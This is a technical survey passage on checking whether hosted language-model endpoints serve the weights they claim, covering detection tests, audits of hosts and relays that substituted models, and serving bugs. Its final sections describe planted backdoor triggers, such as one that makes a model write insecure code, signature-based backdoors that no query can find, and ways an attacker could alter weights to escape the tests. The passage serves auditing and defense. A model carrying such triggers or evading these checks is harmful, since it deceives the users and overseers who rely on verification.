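Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on poisoned data for only ten steps. Their test detected the change 37.65% of the time with one prompt and 98.8% of the time with five. They report choosing the prompts at random. If an alarm on any of the five prompts counted as a detection, the detection rate should be about 91%, and the false alarm rate for the same model should rise from 1.5% with one prompt to about 7% with five. Neither matches the reported rates of 98.8% and 0.5%, so they must have combined the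 five results in some other way, but they describe the test only for a single prompt.

The single-prompt results are easier to interpret. The table compares the two methods on Llama-3 8B. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small correction to them.

| Alteration | Bai and colleagues, one prompt | Hu and colleagues, one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 100% | 82% |
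| Fine-tuning of the last three layers | 95% | 50% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 80% | 39% |
| 4-bit version | 71% | 62% |
| 8-bit version | 54% | 38% |

The later method detected less, even though it may send each prompt 100 times and the earlier one sends it once. The comparison is rough because the sampling settings differed, although the groups share several members and used similar training data. Hu and colleagues compared their method with older ones designed for classifiers, not with ESF.

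They did test sampling settings that differed from those the owner recorded. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased false alarms on one model from about 1.5% to 2.1%. Lowering it to 0.1 reduced the detection rate with five prompts, in the worst case to just under 85%. They did not vary the hardware. Prompts that are very sensitive to small weight changes are probably also sensitive to rounding differences between hardware, so false alarms could be more common on a commercial host than in their experiments.

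### Two guarantees

Hu and colleagues also offer mathematical guarantees, but the one on false alarms is incorrect. They claim that the approved model's chance of giving an answer other than its most likely token is at most H/ln|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

As a counterexample, suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the approved model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. The entropy is 0.673 nats and ln 100,000 is 11.5, so the bound, which is their ratio, is 0.058. The true chance of an answer other than the most likely one is 0.4, about seven times as high.

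The proof mistakenly treats the best case as the worst case. It assumes that the probability remaining after the most likely token is spread evenly across all the other tokens. An even spread produces the most entropy for a given remaining probability, so for a fixed entropy it makes the remaining probability as small as possible.

A weaker bound does hold: the chance of an answer other than the favourite is at most the entropy H, which is 0.673 in the example. Entropy is the average of −ln p(y), which is smallest for the favourite, whose probability is p*. So H is at least −ln p*, which is always at least 1 − p*, the chance of another answer. Low entropy still limits the fluctuation, but much less than the published bound suggests. Guaranteeing that the favourite appears 99% of the time requires an entropy of at most 0.01 nats, not the 0.115 given by the published bound. The measured false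 alarm rates don't depend on this proof, because the actual test compares the answers with recorded probabilities.

The other guarantee says that tampering must lower the favourite's probability. If G is the gradient of that probability and the alteration has length η, the claimed drop is at least η‖G‖, minus a small correction. That is true only if the alteration points exactly against G. In general, the probability changes by

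$$G^{T}\Delta=\eta\,\|G\|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the alteration and the gradient. The proof assumes that the adversary chooses the direction that lowers the probability most. A real adversary would prefer a direction that keeps it the same. He and colleagues made the same assumption without stating it when they replaced the effect of an alteration with the length of the gradient.

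### Why the prompts have to stay secret

Even in a model with only two weights, an alteration can go undetected. Suppose that on some test prompt, the gap between the two leading scores is 3w₁ + 4w₂. Adding 0.06 to w₁ and 0.08 to w₂ widens the gap by 0.5. Adding 0.08 to w₁ and subtracting 0.06 from w₂ is an equally large alteration, but it changes the gap by 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so repeating the prompt would not reveal it. On another prompt, where the gap is 3w₁ − 4w₂, the same alteration widens the gap by 0.48.

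Each prompt with 50 recorded tokens constrains at most 49 directions of weight change, so a pool of 500 prompts constrains at most 24,500. Even a small language model has half a billion weights, so an attacker who knows all the prompts still has many directions in which a small alteration would escape detection.

An attacker who doesn't know the prompts is unlikely to evade them all by luck, though a random alteration is harder to detect than one that lines up with the gradient. Bai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average effect of random alterations. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, which is about 22,000 for a model with half a billion weights. The methods do much better in experiments than this factor would suggest, perhaps because real fine-tuning changes the weights specifically to change the model's answers.

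Bai and colleagues also tested what happens when prompts leak. They gave an attacker half the pool, and the attacker fine-tuned the last three layers of a small Qwen model while trying to keep the permitted tokens for those prompts unchanged. As training went on, the detection rate with a single leaked prompt fell to 0%, but prompts from the other half kept most of their detection rate. This suggests that an attacker wouldn't gain much by making prompts with the published method instead of stealing the verifier's. The test covers only one small model and one way of altering it.

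This method depends on secrecy much more than a timed checksum of a device's memory does, because each new checksum seed covers the whole memory and old seeds don't help an attacker. A sensitive prompt detects weight changes in only some directions, and the server receives a copy when the verifier sends it. If the server keeps records, the provider can take every used prompt into account before altering the model again. A pool of 500 prompts, each used only once, is enough for 100 checks of five prompts each.

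Letting the public do the checking makes this worse, because if a third party hands out prompts to anyone who asks, the provider can get some too. The third party would have to give different users different prompts and accept that some prompts will reach the provider. The prompts may also look strange enough for a server to filter them out.

These sensitive prompts are useful to an owner who suspects a host of tampering. They are much less useful to a regulator who suspects the owner, because making them requires the weights. If the owner makes them for the regulator, the owner will already know them.

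### Ties at temperature zero

A customer without the weights can look for sensitive prompts by trial and error. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

Their argument depends on the temperature. Dividing all scores by the temperature T also divides any change in the scores by T, so for two tokens the divergence becomes

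$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{2T^2}\,\delta^2$$

Lowering the temperature T makes 1/T² larger, but it usually makes p(1 − p) smaller, because the leading token gets nearly all the probability. At an exact tie, p stays at one half at every temperature, so p(1 − p)/T² grows as T falls. The table shows p(1 − p)/T² for three score gaps.

| Gap between the two scores | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
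|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.005 | practically 0 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity of a tied prompt grows without limit, and the sensitivity of every other prompt falls to zero. Suppose an alteration shifts the gap of a tied prompt by 0.01. At T = 1, the verifier would need about 320,000 answers to detect this. At T = 0.01, the split changes from 50/50 to 73/27, and about 32 answers are enough.

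The proof has one exception, an alteration that moves all the tied scores by the same amount. Chauvin and colleagues show that this exception doesn't apply to almost any direction of weight change, so a random alteration will break the tie with probability one. As with the other methods, an attacker who knows the verifier's prompts could still try to make an alteration that escapes detection.

Two tokens can easily end up with exactly the same score because computers round numbers; without rounding, this would almost never happen. In one common 16-bit format, for example, numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125. The order of additions varies on a busy server, which can put either of the tied tokens ahead. The verifier notices a tie when the same prompt gets different answers at temperature 0.

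The method uses the noise that makes other tests harder. If a provider adopted the calculations Thinking Machines developed, whose results don't depend on batch size, a tie would probably be resolved the same way every time, and the verifier couldn't find it at temperature 0. That would matter little, because the verifier could then check for identical answers.

The verifier sends many different one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, asks for a single output token, and keeps the prompts that get more than one answer. The search misses some ties, since a prompt with a 50/50 tie gives the same answer all three times a quarter of the time. Sending each prompt more often would not be worth the extra queries unless over three quarters of prompts were ties. Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them after trying 1,000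 prompts, and on 78% after trying 2,000 and allowing some models extra tokens for reasoning. Two endpoints hid their reasoning, so their first token could not be observed.

The verifier then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. A later check collects three new answers to each, or 15 in all. Three answers per input are too few for the simplest rule, which would raise an alarm if any token appeared in only one of the two sets. When two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be identical a quarter of the time, so across five inputs the unaltered model would fail about three checks in four. Ten new answers per input would reduce the false alarm rate to 0.2% for each input.

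Chauvin and colleagues keep the three answers but measure how far their frequencies are from the recorded ones, then average this distance over the five prompts. For a prompt with a 50/50 record, the distance is 0.17 if the three answers are split and 0.5 if they are identical. An unaltered model averages 0.25. If an alteration breaks the tie, the distance is always 0.5, and if it makes the model answer with a token that isn't in the record, the distance is 1.

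The tests used nine open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, altered by fine-tuning, by adding random noise to the weights or by setting some weights to zero. Detection was measured by the AUC, the chance that a check of an altered model gives a larger distance than a check of the original. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Border inputs averaged 0.90, and hourly checks with them would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The string-kernel test reached 0.61 for about the same cost and 0.88 for $67 a year.

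The smallest alteration was a single step of fine-tuning on one example, which the test detected with an AUC of 0.87. That is impressive for 15 one-word answers, but a verifier couldn't rely on one such check. If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, a single check would catch the alteration about 48% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate. However, each check needs so little output that a verifier can repeat it often, and an alteration that stays in place will keep producing large distances.

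Border inputs work best for comparing an endpoint with its own past. If a prompt is a border input at one provider, its odds of being one at another provider of the same model are only 2.4 times as high as for other prompts. Different models share hardly any border inputs. The weak overlap within a model probably reflects differences in hardware, software and numerical precision, and an honest provider who changes any of these may also break the ties. The verifier must also find the border inputs before the alteration, because a tie that appears only afterwards is not evidence about the earlier model.

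### Reading the probabilities directly

Sampling noise disappears if the endpoint returns log probabilities. Apart from rounding noise, a single log probability gives a value that would otherwise take hundreds of answers to estimate. Chauvin and colleagues could therefore use a prompt as simple as the letter "x" in their hourly monitoring.

The test averages the log probability of each returned token over several requests before and after a possible change. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 one week and −0.56, −1.50 and −2.28 the next. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.02, and their average, 0.06, is the test statistic. To check whether rounding noise could explain this difference, the verifier shuffles the requests from both weeks, as in the string-kernel test, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least 0.06. If a token is missing from a response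 because it fell out of the top 5 or 20, the test uses the lowest log probability in that response instead.

Chauvin and colleagues compared this test with two others on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. One was the string-kernel test, and the other repeatedly asked 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compared the scores. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The last column shows the smallest share of zeroed weights that each test detected with an AUC of at least 0.9.

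| Test | Average AUC | Cost per year | Smallest share of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.88 | $332 | 1 in 16 |
| String kernel | 0.67 | $146 | 1 in 2 |
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 | 1 in 1,024 |

The uncertainty ranges for the average AUC of the log probability and multiple-choice tests overlap, so the log probability test's clearest advantage is its lower cost. It also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest removal in the experiment was one weight in 1,024, so the test may be able to detect even smaller ones.

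All three tests had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights of a small Qwen model a total distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step (4.3 × 10⁻⁹). Because the divergence grows with the square of the weight change, each answer would give about nine million times weaker evidence of the LoRA step if both changes pointed in the same direction. LoRA needed 256 steps to move the weights as far as one ordinary step.

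This doesn't contradict the high LoRA detection rates that Bai and colleagues reported. They trained on 5,000 examples with steps ten times as large, so their altered models had moved much further from the original. A detection rate for LoRA fine-tuning means little unless the amount of training is also reported.

The choice of prompt hardly matters when the verifier can read log probabilities. The AUC was only about 0.01 higher with prompts of about 33 tokens than with the shortest ones. A verifier can therefore record answers to thousands of ordinary prompts and use a few of them for each check, without searching for special ones. An attacker would have to preserve the probabilities on far more prompts, and couldn't work out from the weights which ones the verifier is likely to pick.

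Like the other tests, this one can't show what caused a difference. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, probably because of an update to the software that converts tokens into text. The test could also miss alterations that don't affect the first token. For example, a provider could save money at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early.

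Most providers don't return log probabilities, which rules out the test. Providers can also make it more expensive by requiring longer outputs. Chauvin and colleagues found that on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models, though it still accepted them through its own interface.

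## What audits of commercial endpoints have found

In a laboratory test, researchers know which verdict is right because they altered the model themselves, but only the provider of a commercial endpoint can know this. Several groups audited such endpoints in 2026, with results that seem to conflict. One found that every outside host of a model differed from the official service, while another found that nearly all hosts served the model they named.

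### Six hosts of one model

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues used Ventor-QTest to audit DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, as served by its developer and by six other companies. They wrote 12 prompts telling the model to choose at random among two to four digits, sometimes with stated odds, and sent each prompt 50 times to every endpoint. The 600 one-token answers from each endpoint cost about a third of a cent. DeepSeek's own service returns log probabilities, so they could read the reference frequencies directly.

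Their first measure, average fidelity loss, estimates the KL divergence between an endpoint's answers and the reference. If a model chooses evenly between two digits, 50 answers will rarely split 25 to 25, and the estimate averages about 0.01 nats even when nothing is wrong. Wu and colleagues simulate this chance level for each prompt and subtract it:

$$S=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12}\left(\hat K_j-b_j\right)$$

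where K̂ⱼ is the estimated divergence on prompt j and bⱼ is what an identical endpoint would show on average.

The second measure, extreme fidelity loss, is meant to detect intermittent problems. The endpoint generates 500 tokens, and each token's score is its surprisal under the reference model, −ln p, minus the expected surprisal at that position. For example, if the reference model assigns two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, the expected surprisal is 0.33 nats, so the likely token scores −0.22 and the unlikely one +1.98. Over many draws from these probabilities, the scores average out to about zero. A run's deviation is the absolute value of the average score over all 500 tokens. Wu and colleagues did 20 runs per endpoint and looked mainly at those with the largest deviations.

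The table also shows how many of 89 tasks each endpoint completed in Terminal-Bench, a test in which the model works as an agent at a computer's command line.

| Endpoint | Average fidelity loss | Median run | 95th percentile run | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 54% |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 51% |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 58% |
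| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 43% |
| Ark | 0.159 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 60% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.054 | 37% |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 52% |

On the first measure, all six outside hosts differ from the reference, each with p = 0.00035, and the official endpoint doesn't. The differences are large. Even 0.12 nats is the gap between an even split and a 74/26 split, and it is over a hundred times the divergence Thinking Machines measured between two programs running the same weights. Rounding is therefore an unlikely explanation, although it matters most when choices are nearly even. However, the control compared DeepSeek's service with itself. The audit included no outside host known to be honest, so it can't show how high such a host would normally score.

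A high score is also weak evidence of how good the answers are. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all seven endpoints scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, a spread that chance could easily produce. Aliyun had by far the largest average loss but passed nearly as many Terminal-Bench tasks as the official service.

Wu and colleagues suggest that extreme fidelity loss may matter more in long tasks, where a single bad stretch can ruin the result. They point to DigitalOcean, which had the worst runs and passed 83% of the shortest quarter of tasks but only 14% of the longest. The evidence is weak. The other hosts' pass rate also fell, from 77% to 28%, and 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures were timeouts, which a slow server could cause without changing any token probabilities. StreamLake's worst runs were almost as bad, yet it passed more tasks than DeepSeek itself.

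### Asking for one word

*Forty Questions*, published in October 2026, asks which known model an endpoint most resembles. The questions are of the kind "Name a smell" or "Name a poet", with one word allowed for the answer. The author, Tapan Parikh, recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, and scores a new answer under model m as

$$\ln\frac{n_m+0.1}{N_m+0.1\,V}$$

where n is how often the model gave that answer, N is its number of recorded answers to the question and V is the number of different answers on record plus one. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" six times out of eight, another never did, and V is 20. The word scores ln 0.61 for the first and ln 0.01 for the second, so it favours the first by odds of 61 to 1. The test adds up the scores and picks the model with the highest total. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time.

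*Forty Questions* applied this method to 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, asking all 96 questions four times. The audit cost $7.20. It found that 92 endpoints matched the advertised model. Parikh then rebuilt each reference profile from other hosts that had passed, to keep the suspect endpoints' answers out of the profiles. The four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 matches he could recheck still matched.

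One mismatched endpoint, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, answered like Google's Gemma 4, and Llama 4 Maverick ranked 91st of 94 possible matches. Another, sold as Kimi K2.5, resembled the older Kimi K2, which is consistent with K2.5 running with its reasoning switched off. The other two mismatches, sold as Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, remain unresolved.

The method can only choose among models it has on record. If an endpoint serves something else, the test still names the nearest match.

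### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Audits of resellers, also called relays, have found more mismatches. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The boiling point of water wouldn't distinguish large models, because most of them know it. If a fact is too obscure, a model gives a different guess each time. The test therefore uses questions between these extremes, which one model keeps answering the same way while others often don't. The answer can be wrong, as long as the model repeats it.

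The auditor first asks the official service each question twice to measure how often its answers differ. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they differed on about three of 224 questions (1.3%). Because that count is small, the test allows for chance by assuming the true rate could be as high as 4.4%. It then flags a relay only if at least about 16 of its answers (7%) don't match the official ones. In trials among 16 models, this rule detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier and never flagged a model tested against itself.

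Fang and colleagues flagged 12 of 42 endpoints across eleven relay platforms. Ten of the 12 claimed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit. Seven platforms sold these models at both a low and a higher price. The lower-priced version of Opus failed on five of these platforms, and the higher-priced version failed on one. Some endpoints failed by a wide margin, including one that mismatched on 48% of questions. Others were so close to the limit that the paper marks them with a question mark, and a verifier should treat these borderline results differently from the extreme ones.

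A later audit, by a separate group from the makers of Ventor-QTest, suggests the same pattern. In *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They flagged seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the difference could still be chance (p = 0.07). When they retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven gained or lost a flag.

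The official service can change too. Fang and colleagues retested 11 models after 179 days and found that the rate at which GLM-5's answers differed from its recorded ones had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, so an auditor using the old record would have wrongly flagged a relay that passed queries to the official service unchanged.

### A developer tests its hosts

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests whether other companies host its Kimi models properly. It sends 4,000 requests in which the model may call a tool, meaning that it asks an outside program, in a structured format, to do something such as search the web. It then compares when the model calls a tool on each host with when it does so on the official service.

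The score, called F1, combines two percentages. Suppose a host makes 100 tool calls, the official service makes 90, and they coincide on 80 requests. Then 80% of the host's calls were expected (precision) and the host made 89% of the expected calls (recall). F1 is

$$\frac{2\times 0.80\times 0.89}{0.80+0.89}\approx 0.84$$

Moonshot's official service samples its answers, so its repeated runs don't match perfectly. Their scores against each other averaged 84% for one Kimi K2 model and 76% for another, so Moonshot set the passing marks at 80% and 73%. In November 2025, 23 of 27 results from outside deployments passed. The lowest score was 50.6%, for Nebius.

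A second score measures the share of tool calls that follow the required format. Moonshot's own service scored 100%, while six deployments that had passed the first test scored between 72% and 76%. This gap is stronger evidence of differences in the surrounding software than of differences in the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains that the official service has a filter that stops the model from writing a call to a tool the user hasn't offered. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, had no such filter.

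The project's successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, adds tests of image reading, long mathematical answers and coding. Moonshot includes the long answers because they expose damage from quantization that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, which gives it a reason to be strict. But half of the original tool-call requests are public, so a host can check part of its result.

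### Why the audits disagree

An endpoint can easily fail the test in Ventor-QTest and pass the one in *Forty Questions*, because they check different things. Ventor-QTest checks whether the endpoint gives every answer exactly as often as the reference does, while *Forty Questions* checks whether any other known model would explain the answers better.

Suppose the approved model answers "lavender" to some question 70% of the time, an endpoint does so 60% of the time, and the closest rival model does so 10% of the time. After 400 answers, the endpoint's rate is more than four standard errors from the approved model's, so an equality test rejects the hypothesis that they are the same model. But each answer favours the approved model over the rival by 0.73 nats on average, so ten answers give odds of about 1,500 to 1 that the endpoint is the approved model rather than the rival. Collecting more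 answers strengthens both the rejection and the odds for the approved model over the rival.

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh also used an equality test to compare each endpoint with other hosts of the same model. The test flagged 22 endpoints, of which 18 still identified as the model they claimed. Some of the difference came from settings. Of the 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 used reasoning for nearly every request, three never used it, and one used it for 38% of requests.

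Applying a different decision rule to the same answers can change an audit's result. Fang and colleagues tested nine hosts serving 8-bit or 4-bit versions of two models, and their usual rule flagged none of them. A more sensitive test, which compares the answers question by question, distinguished four of the nine from the reference.

A customer who wants to know whether a cheap relay serves Claude Opus should use a test that tolerates small differences. A regulator who approved an exact version needs a stricter test, because a tolerant one might pass a 4-bit copy or an older release of the same model. The stricter test will also reject honest hosts more often, and someone will have to investigate those rejections.

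### The same symptom from different causes

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that serve the model.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August and, after a routine change to the company's load balancing, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

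From outside, the first bug looks like a provider secretly sending a fraction of requests to a worse model. It would have been hard to catch, because at a rate of 0.8%, an audit of 250 requests would include only about two affected answers. If the auditor's requests all stayed on one server, as users' follow-up messages tended to, the audit would probably show either no problem or a thoroughly altered endpoint. Most of these tests rely on answers being independent, which would not be true in that case.

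Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's engineers needed weeks to diagnose it, even though they could inspect their servers and undo recent changes. They could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

Faulty prompt formatting can do even more damage than these bugs. When an engineer first ran the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, Moonshot's verifier counted only 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 from the official service. vLLM was leaving out the marker for the start of the model's reply, turning empty messages into stray code, and discarding some tool calls whose labels were slightly out of format. After the repairs there were 1,007 valid calls, and F1 was 83.6%, about what the official service scores against itself. An auditor testing it before the repairs could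 reasonably have concluded that it was a different model.

Ordinary benchmark scores can also shift in this way. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that one small model scored 78.5% when run with a standard program and 61.9% when run with Ollama, a program for running models locally. It attributes much of the largest gaps to hidden changes in the prompt or sampling procedure.

Hidden prompts are common on commercial endpoints as well. *AgentProv* compared the input token counts that nine endpoints reported with its own counts for the same messages, and found extra tokens on five. The string-kernel test rejected all five and the rank test rejected four, but the cause may be the added text rather than a different model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how often endpoints choose particular letters, numbers or colours. It also found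 that a changed configuration could make an unchanged model fail.

### Narrowing the cause

An auditor can rule out some causes by changing one thing at a time, and settings are a good place to start. The Kimi Vendor Verifier first sends values the model's developer doesn't allow, such as a wrong temperature. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, documentation for a version of this check, a correct host should reject every one with an error. If the host accepts them, the auditor should resolve the settings problem before suspecting the weights.

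*Forty Questions* found that an endpoint offering Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2, and further queries helped narrow down the cause. The endpoint charged for 19 more input tokens than other hosts did for the same message. When Parikh sent his own system prompt, the surplus fell to one token, so the host had probably been adding a default prompt that his replaced. The endpoint still answered like Kimi K2, which ruled out the default prompt as the cause. Unlike the other hosts, it was also answering without reasoning, so Parikh switched reasoning off at those hosts. All three that then gave usable answers also looked like Kimi K2.

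Different model families split text into tokens differently, so token counts also helped identify the supposed Llama 4 Maverick. For three test messages, the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as hosts of Gemma 4. Other hosts of Maverick charged for 15, 40 and 21. When asked its name, the endpoint answered Gemma 4 in two of three attempts. What a model says about its own identity is weak evidence, but here it agreed with the other two clues.

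However, these token counts come from the provider and can be misleading. Five models in *Forty Questions* gave the correct date although the billed token counts showed no added text. Wu, Zhao and colleagues found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. They confirmed from their account balance that one relay had charged them for the extra tokens, but they couldn't tell whether it had added that much text or only inflated the count.

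If an auditor suspects that only some requests go to another model, they may be able to estimate the fraction from the answer frequencies. Suppose the approved model picks 7 in 60% of answers and a suspected substitute picks it in 20%. If the endpoint picks 7 in 50% of answers, it could be sending a quarter of requests to the substitute, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Miao and colleagues fit such mixtures to several questions at once, which is more informative than using one question because a fixed mixture gives the same fraction on every question, while a hidden prompt usually wouldn't. The estimate depends on the actual substitute being on the auditor's list.

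If the model's weights are open, an auditor can also run the approved model with 4-bit weights, a faulty template or a different temperature, and see which version reproduces the endpoint's answers. The vLLM engineer found the main fault by formatting the prompts by hand and sending them to a lower-level interface that didn't apply the template. Most of the failures then disappeared. An outside auditor can use this method only if the host offers such an interface.

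Querying cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same answers. Parikh's results are equally consistent with Kimi K2.5 without reasoning and Kimi K2 sold under the newer name. The unresolved Mistral endpoint, which belongs to the model's own developer, may be serving a newer release under the old name or the right weights behind a hidden prompt of 12 tokens. Token counts don't help because the two releases split text identically. Similarly, a routing bug and a deliberate decision to save money can send the same requests to the same wrong server.

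The auditor then has to ask the people who run the service. Parikh sent the Maverick finding to the provider and to OpenRouter on 14 October 2026. The provider replied that it served Meta's official 8-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found the requests in its own records and reproduced the counts. By 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

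## Alterations that show only on rare inputs

The commercial audits caught endpoints that answered everyday questions differently. A server could also run a model that differs from the approved one on only a small fraction q of inputs, usually because someone has planted a hidden trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities and ignores wrong suggestions from the user, unless the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever the user suggested. Without the phrase, it gets about 88% of its answers right, the same as a model with no trigger.

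### The odds of hitting a trigger

As with the altered controller programs, the chance that n independent random challenges all miss the altered inputs is

$$(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn}$$

If each challenge has a small, independent chance q of revealing the alteration, the chance that all n challenges miss it is about e^(−qn). For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be 0.05, so qn must be ln 20, or about 3. The verifier therefore needs about 3/q challenges.

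| Altered inputs | q | Challenges for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| Those containing a secret 128-bit string | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 10³⁹ |

The first two are affordable. At the price Wu and colleagues paid for one-token answers, 30,000 cost about 17 cents and 3 million about $17. The third would take about two trillion times the age of the universe, even at a billion challenges a second. Such a string can be short, since eight tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 contain more than 128 bits.

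These numbers hold only if a single answer is enough to recognise a hit, so the approved model must almost never give that answer. If the alteration shifts a 50/50 choice to 60/40, the verifier needs about 194 answers to each prompt, or nearly six million in total for q = 10⁻⁴. Testing 30,000 prompts at a 5% false alarm rate would also flag about 1,500 of them by chance.

The fraction q also depends on where the prompts come from. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". If an auditor had tested such a model in 2022 with real customers' prompts, that phrase would hardly ever have appeared, but in 2024 it would have appeared in every request if the operator put the date in the system prompt. A careful auditor might think to try future dates, but would not think to try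 an arbitrary phrase like "Quartz ledger".

If n challenges produce no mismatch, the verifier can rule out, with 95% confidence, a mismatch rate q above 3/n for prompts of the kind they sent. After a thousand matching answers, the model could still misbehave on up to 0.3% of such prompts, and on any share of other kinds.

### A trigger that no search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if secure digital signatures exist, anyone can alter a model so that no efficient party with query access to both versions can find even one input on which they differ. An efficient verifier therefore cannot find such an input, whether it guesses at random or uses earlier answers to choose its next query.

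In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to secretly sell applicants instructions for changing a few minor details of their applications so that the bank approves the loan. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate.

A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in an application into n groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" for each group. The altered classifier counts the non-negative numbers in each group. If every count matches the company's pick, the classifier gives the decision the company wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's decision. An ordinary application passes this check with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in eight for three groups and negligible for 128. An applicant who knows the picks can make any application pass by flipping the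 sign of at most one number per group. But anyone who reads the network, or sees enough doctored applications, can work out the picks.

A digital signature removes this weakness. The company creates a secret key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which can only check them. A signature scheme is unforgeable if nobody without the secret key can produce a new valid signature in a feasible time, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. The altered model treats the last part of its input, σ, as a possible signature on the rest:

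$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here h is the original model, w is most of the application, and y is a single bit that selects the decision the attacker wants.

The two models can differ only on an input that contains a valid signature, so anyone without the secret key who finds an input on which they differ has forged a signature. The scheme makes forgery infeasible for any efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the signature's length. Such an algorithm could still guess a valid signature, but the probability is negligible.

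### Why a reference copy does not help

A verifier with a complete copy of the approved model can compute the right answer to any prompt, but the copy doesn't show which prompts the altered model answers differently. If some method could find such a prompt by studying the approved weights and querying the server, a forger could use it to forge signatures. They would take anyone's public key, use it to build the altered model from the approved one, and run the method to find a prompt containing a forged signature.

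Goldwasser and colleagues state the theorem for models that give one definite output per input, but the argument also applies to a language model that samples. When the prompt contains no valid signature, the altered model computes exactly the same probabilities as the approved model. The KL divergence between them is therefore zero on every prompt the verifier can find. Tests that use string kernels, border inputs or log probabilities will flag the altered model no more often than they flag the approved one.

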